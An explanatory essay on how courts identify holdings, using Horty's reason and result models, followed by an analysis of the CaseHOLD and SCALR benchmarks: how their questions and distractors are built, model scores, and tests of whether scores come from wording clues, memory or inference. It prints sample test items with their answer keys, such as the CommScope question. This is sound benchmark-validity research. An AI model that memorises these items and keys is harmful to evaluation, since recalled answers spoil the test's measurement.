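Each decision ranks some sets of factors above others. Let U be a set of factors favouring the loser and V a set favouring the winner. The decision ranks V above U if every factor in U was present in the case and V includes everything in R. The rationale is that the court considered U and found R stronger, and any set that contains R is at least as strong as R.

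A collection of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also ranks the second above the first. If the existing collection is consistent, a later court may decide for a side on a particular reason only if adding that decision keeps the collection consistent. If every available reason for one side would make it inconsistent, the court must decide for the other side.

### Working through an example

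Suppose that *Marsh* involved three factors:

- p1, for the customer: she received the disclaimer too late to read it.
- p2, for the customer: the disclaimer was in small print.
- d1, for the shop: the disclaimer covered all loss and theft.

The court ruled for the customer because of p1, so the case is written as ⟨{p1, p2, d1}, {p1}, customer⟩. Under this decision, {p1} outranks {d1}, and so does {p1, p2}, because it includes the court's reason.

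In the next case the ticket again arrives late, but in large type. The factors are p1 and d1. Only d1 favours the shop, so a ruling for the shop would have to give {d1} as its reason. That would rank {d1} above {p1}, the reverse of the ranking in *Marsh*, so the court must rule for the customer.

Now suppose the late ticket goes to a regular who knows the terms. This adds a second factor for the shop, d2, to p1 and d1. The court still cannot rule for the shop on d1 alone, but it can give d2 as its reason, because no court has yet compared d2 with p1. It may either distinguish *Marsh* in this way or follow it, and both decisions are consistent with the earlier cases. If it distinguishes *Marsh*, it adds a new ranking, {d2} above {p1}, and the next regular in the same position must lose.

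Horty also described a rival, the result model, in which the court's reason has no force of its own. A precedent governs a new case only if that case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the winner and no additional factor favouring the loser. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. If Marsh won, a customer with everything in her favour that Marsh had, and nothing more against her, must also win.

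Under the result model, *Marsh* does not govern the case of the ticket in large type. That customer's case has p1 but not p2, so it is weaker than Marsh's, and the court may rule for either side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a version of the reason model in which each court's reason includes every factor on the winning side. The models therefore differ in what counts as the holding, and the table shows how much that affects which later cases *Marsh* governs.

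| Factors in the new case | If the holding is p1 | If the holding is p2 | If the holding is p1 and p2 together (the result model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, d1 | Customer must win | Customer must win | Customer must win |
| p1, d1 | Customer must win | Either side may win | Either side may win |
| p2, d1 | Either side may win | Customer must win | Either side may win |
| p1, d1, d2 | Either side may win | Either side may win | Either side may win |

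The facts and result of *Marsh* are the same in every column. The invented opinion supports the first reading, because the court reasoned that the ticket came too late and did not mention the print size. If the court had written only that "this ticket" could not protect the shop, a reader would have little basis for choosing one reading over another.

The result model gives later courts wide freedom to distinguish precedents. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a field of law with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ (about 67 million) combinations. A lawyer can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a new case from an old one, and the reason model only partly solves this problem. The paper proposes dividing disputes into separate issues. None of its issues depends on more than five elements, so at most 32 precedents would settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would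 settle the whole field, even under the result model.

### Rereading the earlier case

Under the reason model, a court may not add a fact of the old case to its holding so that the new case falls outside it, though judges sometimes do this. In the case of the late ticket in large type, a court that wants the shop to win might say that *Marsh* covered only late disclaimers in small print. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and gives a real example. The doctrine of common employment once prevented workers from suing their employer for injuries that fellow employees caused. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by rereading the old precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

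Raz's conditions allow this change, since Marsh still gets her $900 under the rule with the extra condition. Horty regards it as implied overruling. The reason model could treat it as ordinary distinguishing if the large type counted as a new factor for the shop. Mullins points out that this approach seems reasonable for type size, since large type is easier to read, but does not work in general. For example, not having bribed anyone does not count in a defendant's favour, even though a bribe would count against them. Sometimes the court also has no information about whether the fact was present.

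If courts may reread precedents without limit, each court can expand the holding of an unwelcome precedent until it includes every factor that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that once courts have done this to every case, the reason model gives the same answers as the result model. The reasons that judges wrote would then place no formal constraint on anyone. When Horty extended the reason model to facts that come in degrees, such as how late a ticket arrived, it also turned into the result model. He proposed a repair in *Modifying the reason model* (2020).

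Mullins defends the reason model by separating the two practices according to their effects. Distinguishing adds a ranking to the law, as the regular customer's case did, while rereading removes one, so that nobody knows whether a late disclaimer alone defeats the shop. Mullins therefore classifies rereading as a constrained form of overruling, which weakens a precedent but cannot reverse its result. Mullins also suggests that a court's own statement of its reason constrains later courts informally, and that once other judges have repeated a reading of a case, the next judge will find it harder to adopt a different one. This is a realistic account of how lawyers behave, but in giving it Mullins concedes a good deal to Stone, because the limits now come partly from later cases.

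The legal scholar Richard Re (not the judge who wrote *Stare Decisis*) accepts that courts may adopt a narrower reading of a precedent than the best one, but only when the precedent is ambiguous enough for both readings to be reasonable. If the precedent is clear, he treats a narrower reading as a partial overruling, which requires special justification.

### When several holdings are defensible

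Horty's model takes the factors and the reason as given. Someone has to choose them first, and that means deciding again how generally to state the holding. In *Donoghue*, let p1 be that the product reached the consumer with no chance of examination, p2 that it was food or drink, and d1 that the consumer had no contract with the manufacturer. The headnote's version of the holding requires both p1 and p2, while Atkin's concluding statement requires only p1. Suppose a woman's skin reacts to badly made soap that a friend bought in a sealed packet. Her case has p1 and d1 but not p2. Under Atkin's version the manufacturer owes her a duty of care. Under the headnote's version, *Donoghue* does not settle whether it does.

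A careful lawyer in 1932 could have defended either sentence. Atkin's opinion gave more support to his own sentence, but the headnote stayed closer to the facts and to his warning against stating the law too broadly. A case like this has a range of defensible holdings rather than a single correct one.

The range of plausible readings still has limits. *Donoghue* cannot mean that manufacturers are liable only to people with whom they have contracts, because Mrs Donoghue had no contract with Stevenson and would have lost. It also cannot mean that they are liable however careful they were, because her claim was that Stevenson had been careless. A rule confined to snails fits the result but none of the reasoning. Many cases have a much narrower range than *Donoghue*, and in some, such as *Marsh*, the remaining choices are minor, like whether to write "repair shop" or "business".

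The range of plausible holdings can also change after a case is decided. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), a man caught a skin disease from chemicals left in woollen underwear, and the manufacturer argued that *Donoghue* covered only things people eat or drink. The Privy Council rejected the argument. The headnote's version of the holding in *Donoghue* had been a respectable answer four years earlier. Few lawyers would have offered it after 1936, even though Privy Council decisions do not bind English courts.

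## How CaseHOLD makes a multiple-choice test out of holdings

A test of holdings needs an answer key, and it is unclear who should write one for a case like *Donoghue*, which supports several defensible holdings. Hiring lawyers to write it would be expensive, and they would sometimes disagree. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) instead uses answers that judges had already written. Its dataset, CaseHOLD (Case Holdings on Legal Decisions), contains 53,137 multiple-choice questions that a program extracted from American court opinions.

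### From a citation to a question

The raw material was Harvard Law Library's collection of decisions from federal and state courts, about 3.4 million of them since 1965. Zheng and colleagues set aside a random tenth for CaseHOLD. The program then made each question as follows:

1. Find a citation followed by a holding statement, which for this purpose means text in brackets that begins with "holding".
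2. Cut out the holding statement and leave a placeholder in the gap. The missing statement is the correct answer.
3. Keep the citing passage around the gap, mostly the text before it. The passage has a fixed length, so it may start in the middle of a sentence. The average is 136 words.
4. Compare the correct answer with holding statements from other citations, and take the four most similar as distractors, or wrong options. Skip any whose similarity is above 0.75.
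5. Put the five options in random order.

A model reads the citing passage and chooses the statement that fills the gap from a list of options. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The method is cheap because judges have already done the labelling. Most legal datasets had stayed small because paying lawyers to label documents was expensive. The difficulty of the questions is also easy to adjust by changing the passage length, the number of options or the cap.

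### Choosing wrong options by their words

The measure in step 4 is TF-IDF similarity, which scores how many distinctive words two texts share and ignores word order and meaning. (The letters stand for "term frequency–inverse document frequency".) Each word in a holding statement gets a weight:

weight = (number of times the word occurs in the statement) × log(N ÷ n)

N is the number of statements in the pool, and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in nearly every statement, such as "the", has a weight close to zero, while a rare word has a high one. To compare two statements, a program multiplies the two weights of each shared word and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the product of the two statements' lengths, where a statement's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the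 same words in the same proportions.

Suppose the correct answer is "a repair shop cannot rely on a disclaimer", a shortened holding from the invented bicycle case *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*. In an imaginary pool of 10,000 statements, "disclaimer" and "hotel" each occur in 10, so with base-10 logarithms each has a weight of 3. "Repair", "shop", "insure", "stock", "posted" and "exclusion" each occur in 100 and have a weight of 2. "Rely" occurs in 1,000 and has a weight of 1. The other words are so common that their weights are close to zero.

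| Another statement in the pool | Shared words that count | Similarity to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A repair shop can rely on a disclaimer | repair, shop, rely, disclaimer | 18 ÷ (√18 × √18) = 1.00 |
| A repair shop must insure its stock | repair, shop | 8 ÷ (√18 × √16) = 0.47 |
| A hotel can rely on a posted exclusion | rely | 1 ÷ (√18 × √18) = 0.06 |

The hotel statement concerns nearly the same legal problem as *Marsh* but scores lowest because it uses different words. The insurance statement would qualify as a distractor even though it has nothing to do with disclaimers. The cap excludes the highest-scoring statement, which contradicts *Marsh*. Zheng and colleagues added the cap to remove options that nobody could tell apart from the answer. It probably also removes some of the most instructive wrong answers, since a court that rules the other way on the same point tends to use the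 same vocabulary.

Most distractors are probably well below the similarity cap, since *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that their average similarity to the correct answer is 0.30.

### A question about a trademark

The example in Zheng and colleagues' paper comes from a dispute over the restaurant name Del Monico's. The defendants argued that the plaintiffs had to show an effect on consumers at large. The judge answered that unauthorised use of the name was likely to confuse the public, and cited *CommScope, Inc. of N.C. v. CommScope (U.S.A)*, a 2011 decision. The program blanked out the judge's description of that decision and offered five options, which in paraphrase are:

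- A. The plaintiff had a claim under section 349, a New York consumer protection law, because it alleged that the defendant had deliberately registered a company name confusingly similar to the CommScope trademark.
- B. The plaintiff had a claim for breach of contract, because it alleged that the government had failed to buy insurance as agreed.
- C. The plaintiff had a claim for tortious interference, which roughly means wrongly disrupting someone's contract or business.
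- D. The plaintiff had no claim for inducing a breach of contract, because she had not alleged facts showing that there was an enforceable contract.
- E. The plaintiff had a claim in his individual capacity.

The answer is A. All five options are about whether a plaintiff had "stated" a claim, meaning alleged enough for the case to continue, and the program presumably picked the other four because they share that wording. Only A mentions names or confusion, and it also contains the word "CommScope", which occurs twice in the citation just before the gap, so someone who had never heard of section 349 could get this question right.

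The example shows that the program chooses distractors for their similarity to the answer and never compares them with the citing passage, so a distractor may have nothing to do with the judge's point. One example can't show how hard the other 53,136 questions are.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on AI models from the company that owns Westlaw, used 1,000 CaseHOLD questions in their evaluation. They write that the task "cannot be solved by surface pattern matching", because the distractors are genuine holdings from other cases. That reason is too weak. Genuine holdings all sound like law, so a model can't succeed by spotting a fake, but it can still look for the option whose subject matches the passage. (Later researchers have altered the passages to find out how much models depend on such clues.)

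### The first scores

Zheng and colleagues built CaseHOLD to test whether pretraining a language model on legal text helps it with legal tasks. In pretraining, a model learns from a large body of text before anyone trains it for a particular task. Lawyers generally believe that legal language is distinctive, so legal pretraining ought to help, but earlier studies had found little or no benefit. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the tasks in those studies were too easy, or not distinctively legal enough, to show one.

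"When Does Pretraining Help?", the paper that introduced CaseHOLD, compared several versions of BERT, an early Google language model that learned by predicting hidden words, with a BiLSTM, an older type of neural network.

| Model | Text it learned from before training on CaseHOLD | Macro F1 on CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | None, apart from ready-made numerical representations of words | 0.399 |
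| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 0.613 |
| BERT (double) | Books and Wikipedia, with twice as much training | 0.623 |
| Legal-BERT | Books and Wikipedia, then court decisions | 0.680 |
| Custom Legal-BERT | Court decisions only, with a vocabulary drawn from legal text | 0.695 |

Zheng and colleagues then trained all five models on CaseHOLD questions with the answers supplied, and tested them on questions they had not seen. The models scored each option separately, paired with the passage, and the option with the highest score became the answer.

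Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each answer position. For position A, precision is the share of the model's A answers that were correct, and recall is the share of questions with the answer A that the model got right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average over the five positions. The measure penalises a model that favours one position. A model that always answered A would be right on about 20% of the questions. Its precision for A would be 0.2 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Its F1 for the other four positions would be zero, so its macro F1 would be 0.07.

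The distinction between macro F1 and accuracy hardly matters for CaseHOLD, because the options are in random order and little would lead a model to favour one position. Demir found that macro F1 was within 0.002 of plain accuracy for every model in a later test. The best model in 2021 therefore got about 70% of the questions right. By October 2026, the best models in Demir's test scored about 88%.

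Custom Legal-BERT beat BERT (double) by 7.2 points on CaseHOLD, but by only 1.4 points at finding unfair clauses in online terms of service and 1.6 at recognising sentences that overrule a precedent. Zheng and colleagues concluded that legal pretraining helps most when a task is both difficult and distinctively legal. Recognising overruling sentences was so easy that ordinary BERT already scored 0.958, and consumer contracts don't read much like court decisions.

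The CaseHOLD paper measures how distinctively legal a task is by how much better Legal-BERT predicts the answers than BERT does before either has trained on the task. CaseHOLD scored highest. The argument that this score predicts the benefit of legal pretraining is plausible, but it rests on three tasks, and the score itself depends on the same kind of pretraining.

Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the cited cases. The random split kept the citing opinions out of the pretraining text, but many of the opinions they cite, and other opinions describing the same cases, must have been in the remaining 90%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Legal-BERT may have benefited from seeing key words alongside similar holdings. When they cut each passage to its first five words, Legal-BERT still led BERT (double) by about 4 points. With more than 20 words, the lead averaged about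 6 points and did not clearly grow as the passages got longer. They suggest that a single key word, such as a case name, could account for much of the lead.

They also read some of the questions on which the two models disagreed. In a few, Legal-BERT seemed to pick up on a legal cue, such as the difference between "may" and "must", or the phrase "but see", which warns that the cited case points the other way. In general, though, such phrases did not predict which model would do better.

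One law student scored 0.94 on a pilot version of the dataset, though Zheng and colleagues caution that the pilot may have used a different similarity cap. The score suggests that a trained reader could find the expected answer to most of the pilot questions, but one student's score on the pilot is only a rough guide to how lawyers in general would do on CaseHOLD.

### What the questions leave out

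CaseHOLD gives the model the name of the cited case and roughly 136 words by a later judge, but not the opinion itself, which a lawyer would start by reading to find out what the case held. The model therefore can't apply the tests of Wambaugh, Goodhart, or Abramowicz and Stearns, which all require the opinion.

That leaves a model two ways to find the answer. It can recall the cited case from its training, or work out from the passage what the judge needed a case to say. Zheng and colleagues intended to test both, since they describe the goal as understanding case names and their holdings, and how to reframe a holding to support an argument. Lawyers do fit precedents to arguments, but a lawyer who guesses what a case held from the argument it is meant to support, without reading the case, takes a serious risk.

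The answer key is also limited because a correct answer may state only part of what the cited court decided. In a plain-language summary of their work, Zheng and colleagues describe a holding statement as the conclusion of the cited case "as relevant to the citing case".

Suppose a judge in a dispute over a software licence cites *Marsh* as "holding that a customer cannot agree to a term she has had no chance to read". A second judge, who wants to rule for a repair shop, cites it as "holding that a late ticket in small print did not protect the shop". CaseHOLD's program would turn these citations into two questions with different correct answers. The first version is broader than the fair statement of the holding, and the second is narrower because it includes the small print, which the *Marsh* court never relied on. A model could get both questions right by choosing the only option about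 disclaimers or tickets, and it would get no credit for noticing that each judge had misstated the holding.

Zheng and colleagues knew that lawyers reframe holdings, and note that first-year law students practise doing so persuasively. They propose a future version of the test in which the correct holding is slanted differently from the passage around it. A model would then have to recognise the ruling even when its wording did not suit the judge's argument.

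The program also does not check whether text introduced by the word "holding" is a holding. If a judge uses the word to introduce a dictum, the dictum becomes the correct answer. Even the *CommScope* example is not a holding in the strict sense, because it comes from a federal trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

CaseHOLD also largely avoids the problem of how broadly to state a rule. In a question about *Donoghue*, a model might have to choose between a manufacturer's duty of care and four rulings from unrelated negligence cases. It probably wouldn't have to choose between a duty that covers food and drink and one that covers all products, the point still in dispute in *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*.

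### SCALR and the questions before the Supreme Court

SCALR (Supreme Court Assessment of Legal Reasoning) is a smaller test that starts from the legal question instead of a later citation. It is one of the 162 tasks in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models. For each case it hears, the US Supreme Court publishes the question it has agreed to review. SCALR pairs that question with five holding statements, and the model has to choose the one that describes the Court's answer.

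Its developers collected the questions from the Court's website, which has them from the 2001 term onwards, and the holding statements from databases of court opinions. They then narrowed the material in several ways:

- They kept only cases in which the Court had agreed to review exactly one question, so that the holding statement would be likely to address it.
- They used only descriptions of Supreme Court decisions that began with "holding that". Lower courts often rule on the same issue earlier in the same case, and including their holdings could have made some questions impossible to answer.
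- For each case they took the longest description available, on the theory that it would contain enough detail.
- They removed questions that nobody could answer without knowing a particular case, such as whether the Court should overrule its decision in *Harris v. United States*.

This left SCALR with 571 questions. For each question, the developers used as distractors the four other holding statements with the highest TF-IDF similarity to it. Choosing distractors that resemble the question, rather than the answer as in CaseHOLD, makes it harder for a model to succeed by matching words.

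The published example is *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011). The question was whether a federal law on arbitration, the private settlement of disputes outside court, prevents states from refusing to enforce arbitration agreements that do not allow claims on behalf of a whole class of people. In the correct option, the federal law overrides a California rule that required class arbitration. All four distractors also concern arbitration, so the solver has to find the option that answers the whole question. One distractor describes class arbitration as too different from the ordinary kind for a court to presume that the parties agreed to it. Another states that federal law overrides state law but does not mention classes.

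Hazy Research's *scalr*, the task's page on a Stanford University website, gives early scores on a random sample of 172 questions. A program that always chose the option with the highest TF-IDF similarity to the question got 27.9%, not far above chance. The score was low because the distractors are the statements in the rest of the pool that are most similar to the question, so word matching works only when the correct holding is even more similar.

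An embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, scored 46.5%. After training on CaseHOLD, it scored 50.0%, a gain of six questions. The training apparently did little to improve its ability to match a legal question to its answer, though this is limited evidence because both the model and the sample were small.

On the same set, GPT-4 scored 81.4%. The human score was 86.0%, based on only 50 of the questions. The most recent separate scores for SCALR are in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which used its own random sample of 172 questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 86.98%, DeepSeek-R1 85.28% and GPT-4o 84.30%.

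Yu and colleagues write that o1-preview outperformed humans, but the gap is less than one percentage point, and a human score of 43 out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 93%. The scores show only that the best models of early 2025 had reached roughly the human level. Chen and colleagues ran all 571 questions on newer models in 2026, but averaged the results with those from other legal reasoning tests. The strongest models have improved a great deal since o1-preview, and SCALR probably can't distinguish them well now.

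SCALR shares several of CaseHOLD's limits. The test still leaves out the opinion, and its correct answers are again descriptions written by later judges. It also supplies the legal question, although working out what question the court had to settle is a large part of finding a holding. A model may even be able to choose correctly without identifying who won, as in the *Concepcion* example, where no option has California's rule surviving.

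Supreme Court decisions are among the most widely discussed in American law, so models may be especially prone to answering questions about them from memory. The developers wanted to measure understanding of legal language rather than knowledge of particular cases. According to lexeme-dev's *SCALR*, the project's original page, they at first supplied the questions only by email because they worried about data leakage, where test questions end up in the text that models learn from.

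*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI legal research tools, reuses 30 of the SCALR questions without the answer options. The tools had to write their own answers, which evaluators compared with the holding statements in the answer key. This means a tool can't work by elimination and has to determine which way the Court ruled.

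## Whether high scores come from wording, memory or reasoning

In 2021 the best models for CaseHOLD were small ones that researchers had trained on court decisions and then on thousands of CaseHOLD questions. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests that includes CaseHOLD, reports 75.4% for one of these, CaseLaw-BERT. Early chatbots did worse without that training. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) reports 59.3% for ChatGPT. By May 2025 the gap had almost closed. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.744 for GPT-4o on all 5,314 questions in the test set, with no examples or extra training. In October 2026 the best model in Demir's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 88.2% of the questions right.

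Perplexity's pplx-decider was almost level with Gemini at 88.1%. It is a decision model, a language model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Demir tested ten models, mostly small and cheap ones, so larger models may well score higher. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.5% for two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, but it used only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about five points either way. Prompts probably matter too. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.4% in Demir's test and 62.2% in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026), which averaged scores across five ways of prompting.

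Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in all three model families that Arvin tested. That doesn't explain the high scores, because a larger model should be better at picking up clues in the wording, at remembering cases and at reasoning. To separate these three explanations, researchers have to remove some of the information and see how the score changes.

### Clues in the wording

Two of the questions that Arvin prints differ greatly in how much the wording helps. The first comes from an opinion on the Coast Guard's power to board ships. The judge writes that officers may stop an American vessel on the high seas without any suspicion, and may search it more intrusively "on the basis of reasonable suspicion". The judge then cites *United States v. Wright-Barker*. All five options mention the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches, but only one mentions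 reasonable suspicion or the high seas. All eight of Arvin's models chose it, and a reader with no legal training probably would too. Judges usually state a point just before they cite a case for it, so the words before the citation often contain most of the answer.

The second question comes from the footnotes of an opinion about whether someone who never formally ordered a telephone service can still count as a customer. The text before the gap is mostly citations. Two options concern the filed-rate doctrine, which requires regulated companies to charge the prices they have filed with a regulator, and another reads only "the doctrine does not apply in such circumstances". The models split between three answers, so at least two of those answers were wrong. Amazon's Nova Pro explained that it chose its answer because "it addresses a relevant doctrine in a manner consistent with the input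 text". That explanation describes matching by topic, although a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

Arvin also counted how many different answers the eight models gave to each question.

| Different answers among the eight models | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,165 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 1,987 | 58.0% |
| 3 | 923 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 221 | 29.9% |
| 5 | 18 | 17.4% |

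All eight models gave the same answer on 41% of the test questions. The smallest model had only 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so most of these questions must be easy. The unanimous questions alone account for between 37 and 38 points of every model's score. Agreement doesn't show why a question is easy, though. On about 170 of the unanimous questions, the shared answer was wrong. Models from three different companies are unlikely to do that by chance, so on some of those questions a wrong option may fit the passage better than the judge's own words do.

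A more direct test would be a program that picks whichever option shares the most distinctive words with the passage. Such a program scored 27.9% on SCALR, the test built from Supreme Court questions. It ought to do better on CaseHOLD, where the wrong options resemble only the correct answer, than on SCALR, where they resemble the question, but nobody appears to have published the result. *LexGLUE* reports 22.4% on CaseHOLD for a classifier based on word counts, and *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* gives the same figure for random guessing. One number may have been copied from the other, or the classifier may have performed no better than chance. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that word matching fails.

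Another useful check is to hide the passage. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) did this with tests of everyday knowledge, by having a model choose the most probable answer without seeing the question. If the options don't reveal the answer, the score should be close to chance. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also has the model guess the missing question from the options, and then has another model judge the guess. This helps to distinguish a model that has exploited a quirk in the options from one that has inferred the question.

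There seems to be no published score of this kind for CaseHOLD either. One would be useful because the way the questions were built may give the answer away. A program picked each distractor for its similarity to the correct answer, but never checked whether the distractors resembled one another. Suppose the answer is "a repair shop cannot rely on a disclaimer", and two of the distractors are "a repair shop must insure its stock" and "a hotel must display any disclaimer". Both distractors share distinctive words with the answer but not with each other. A model given only the options could choose the one that most resembled the rest. It would probably score above 20%, although nobody knows by how much.

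Zheng and colleagues came closest to such a test when they cut each passage to its first five words. They kept the opening words because the words nearest the gap are likely to be the most useful. The first five words seldom include the name of the cited case or the point in dispute, but Legal-BERT still beat BERT (double) by 3.9 points. Without any clues, both models would have scored about 20%, so Legal-BERT must have used some clue in those words or in the options. The lead is too small to show that such clues account for much of a modern score.

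### Memory of the cited case

Court opinions are public, and language models learn from a great deal of public text, so a model might recognise *Wright-Barker* and remember the holding. To test this, Arvin had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every passage with fictitious citations, changing the names, numbers and courts but leaving the legal discussion alone. In one passage, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide*, and *Ellenburg*, 519 F.3d at 198, became *Johnson*, 620 P.2d at 345. The typical rewrite changed about a tenth of the text.

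GPT-4o's macro F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. Since 12% of the answers changed while the score fell by just 1.6 points, many of those answers must have gone from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with memory. As Arvin notes, other researchers have found that even an extra space in a prompt can change a model's answer.

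Demir repeated the experiment on ten models with 500 random questions and added an automatic check on the rewriting. The check rejected 94 rewrites, mostly because they had changed too much of the passage. On the remaining 406 questions, Demir also tried deleting the cited case's citation from the passage, and then showing the models only the citation and the answer options. All ten models scored slightly higher on these 406 questions than on the full test, so the sample is a little easier than CaseHOLD as a whole.

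| Model | Original passage | Fictitious names and citations | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| d1-ultra | 86.2% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 63.1% |
| Jev | 78.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 50.0% |
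| GLM 5.3 Flash | 77.6% | 72.7% | 74.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 73.8% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

Surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that Gemini picked the correct holding in about three-quarters of cases without the passage. GPT-4o had scored roughly the same a year earlier with the passage.

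Not all of that is memory, because a citation can contain clues, like the company name in the *CommScope* question. A name that begins "United States v." often belongs to a criminal case, which may be enough to rule out some distractors. The scores in this column also include any help from clues in the answer options. GPT-4o-mini's 34.7% is a rough upper limit on what it could score from the options alone, since adding a citation is unlikely to have lowered its score. Gemini's score is 40 points higher. Gemini may also be better at using clues, but most of a difference that large probably comes from knowing more cases.

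Memory matters much less when the models are given the passage. Fictitious citations lowered the ten models' scores by 0.5 to 5.7 points, and removing the citation lowered them by 0.5 to 5.2. Each score has a margin of error of at least three points, so the smallest drops may not be real.

Demir concludes that models "know much of the case law but do not depend on it". That is right if it means that they could manage without their memory, but they may still use it. Gemini can reach most answers either from memory or without it, so it keeps most of its score when memory is blocked, whether or not it used memory when it could. Wambaugh's test went wrong on the two grounds in *Bakke* for the same reason.

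The two routes also seem to fail on many of the same questions. Gemini missed 16.5% of the questions without the citation and 25.6% without the passage. If these failures were unrelated, both routes would fail on only about 4% of questions (0.165 × 0.256), but Gemini missed 11% when it had both the whole passage and the citation. It may sometimes rely on the wrong source, or some questions may not have a clearly best answer.

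In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) made a smaller change, replacing only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". They tested six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which changed their answers on between 0% and 21.7% of the questions. The software could detect a case name in only 24 questions, so a single changed answer moves these figures by about four points. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the name may be redundant because the passage already contains what the model needs, which fits Demir's larger experiment.

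None of these experiments deals well with a second kind of memory. A model may have read the citing opinion itself, including the words that the program later removed. Changing the names disguises the passage but leaves about nine-tenths of its text intact. Arvin argues that the changes make the text substantially different from anything in a model's training, though he accepts that the experiment isn't conclusive. Demir accepts that the checks can't rule out that the models saw the passages in training. Researchers could avoid the problem by running the CaseHOLD program on opinions issued after a model's training ended. The model might still know the older cases they cite, but it could not have memorised the passages.

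### What a model can infer from the passage

If verbatim memory is not the main explanation, most of the score comes from the passage and the options. One of Arvin's rewritten questions cites *Johnson* at 620 P.2d 345, but no case with that name and citation held anything about the point in the passage, so nobody can know its holding. GPT-4o still chose the expected answer to nearly three-quarters of such questions. This makes it fairly clear that it was working out what the judge needed a case to say at that point in the argument and choosing the option that said it.

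This is a real legal skill, but it differs from reading a case and finding its rule. A lawyer reading an unfamiliar opinion uses it to guess why the judge has cited a case, and a lawyer drafting a brief uses it to work out what sort of authority each sentence needs. Suppose a judge writes that a gym cannot enforce a waiver that it emailed to members after they had joined, and cites *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the late ticket. A model could infer from that sentence alone that *Marsh* held something about terms that a customer sees too late. It could not infer that *Marsh* concerned a repair shop, that the shop had admitted carelessness, or that the court had left open the question of a notice on the wall. A reader needs those details to decide how broadly *Marsh* applies and whether the gym judge was right to rely on it.

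The inference also seems to be short. Duan and colleagues ran three models with and without thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their many tests included 200 questions from CaseHOLD and 200 single-answer questions from another legal test, disc-law.

| Model | CaseHOLD, without thinking | CaseHOLD, with thinking | disc-law, without thinking | disc-law, with thinking |
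|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.0% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 72.0% | 96.0% |

Thinking raised all three models' scores on the other legal questions by 11 to 24 points. On CaseHOLD, it helped one model and slightly hurt the other two. The larger Qwen model's drop amounts to eight questions, which could be chance, but CaseHOLD shows none of the large, consistent gains in the right-hand columns. Demir's results are similar. Gemini reached 88.2% on its lowest reasoning setting above none, and pplx-decider reached 88.1% without writing anything.

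Much smaller models also score fairly well. In Duan and colleagues' test, two decision models with only 0.8 billion parameters scored 62% and 64%. Demir retrained Zheng and colleagues' 2021 legal version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and it scored 75.7%, slightly above GPT-4o. That comparison favors BERT, because it was trained on more than 42,000 CaseHOLD questions with their answers and may have learned quirks of the test, such as a tendency for the correct option to resemble the others. Models can also draw inferences without writing them down. Still, models this small would be unlikely to do so well if most CaseHOLD questions required the kind of careful argument lawyers use to separate a holding from a dictum.

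The distractors are part of the reason. A model would have to reject an option that decides the same point the other way to show that it had followed the judge's argument and not just the topic. CaseHOLD probably includes few such options, because it caps how similar a distractor can be to the correct holding. A model can answer many of the questions by recognising the topic precisely enough. Demir found that most models still pick a holding after the right one is removed, as one would expect if they choose the option with the nearest topic.

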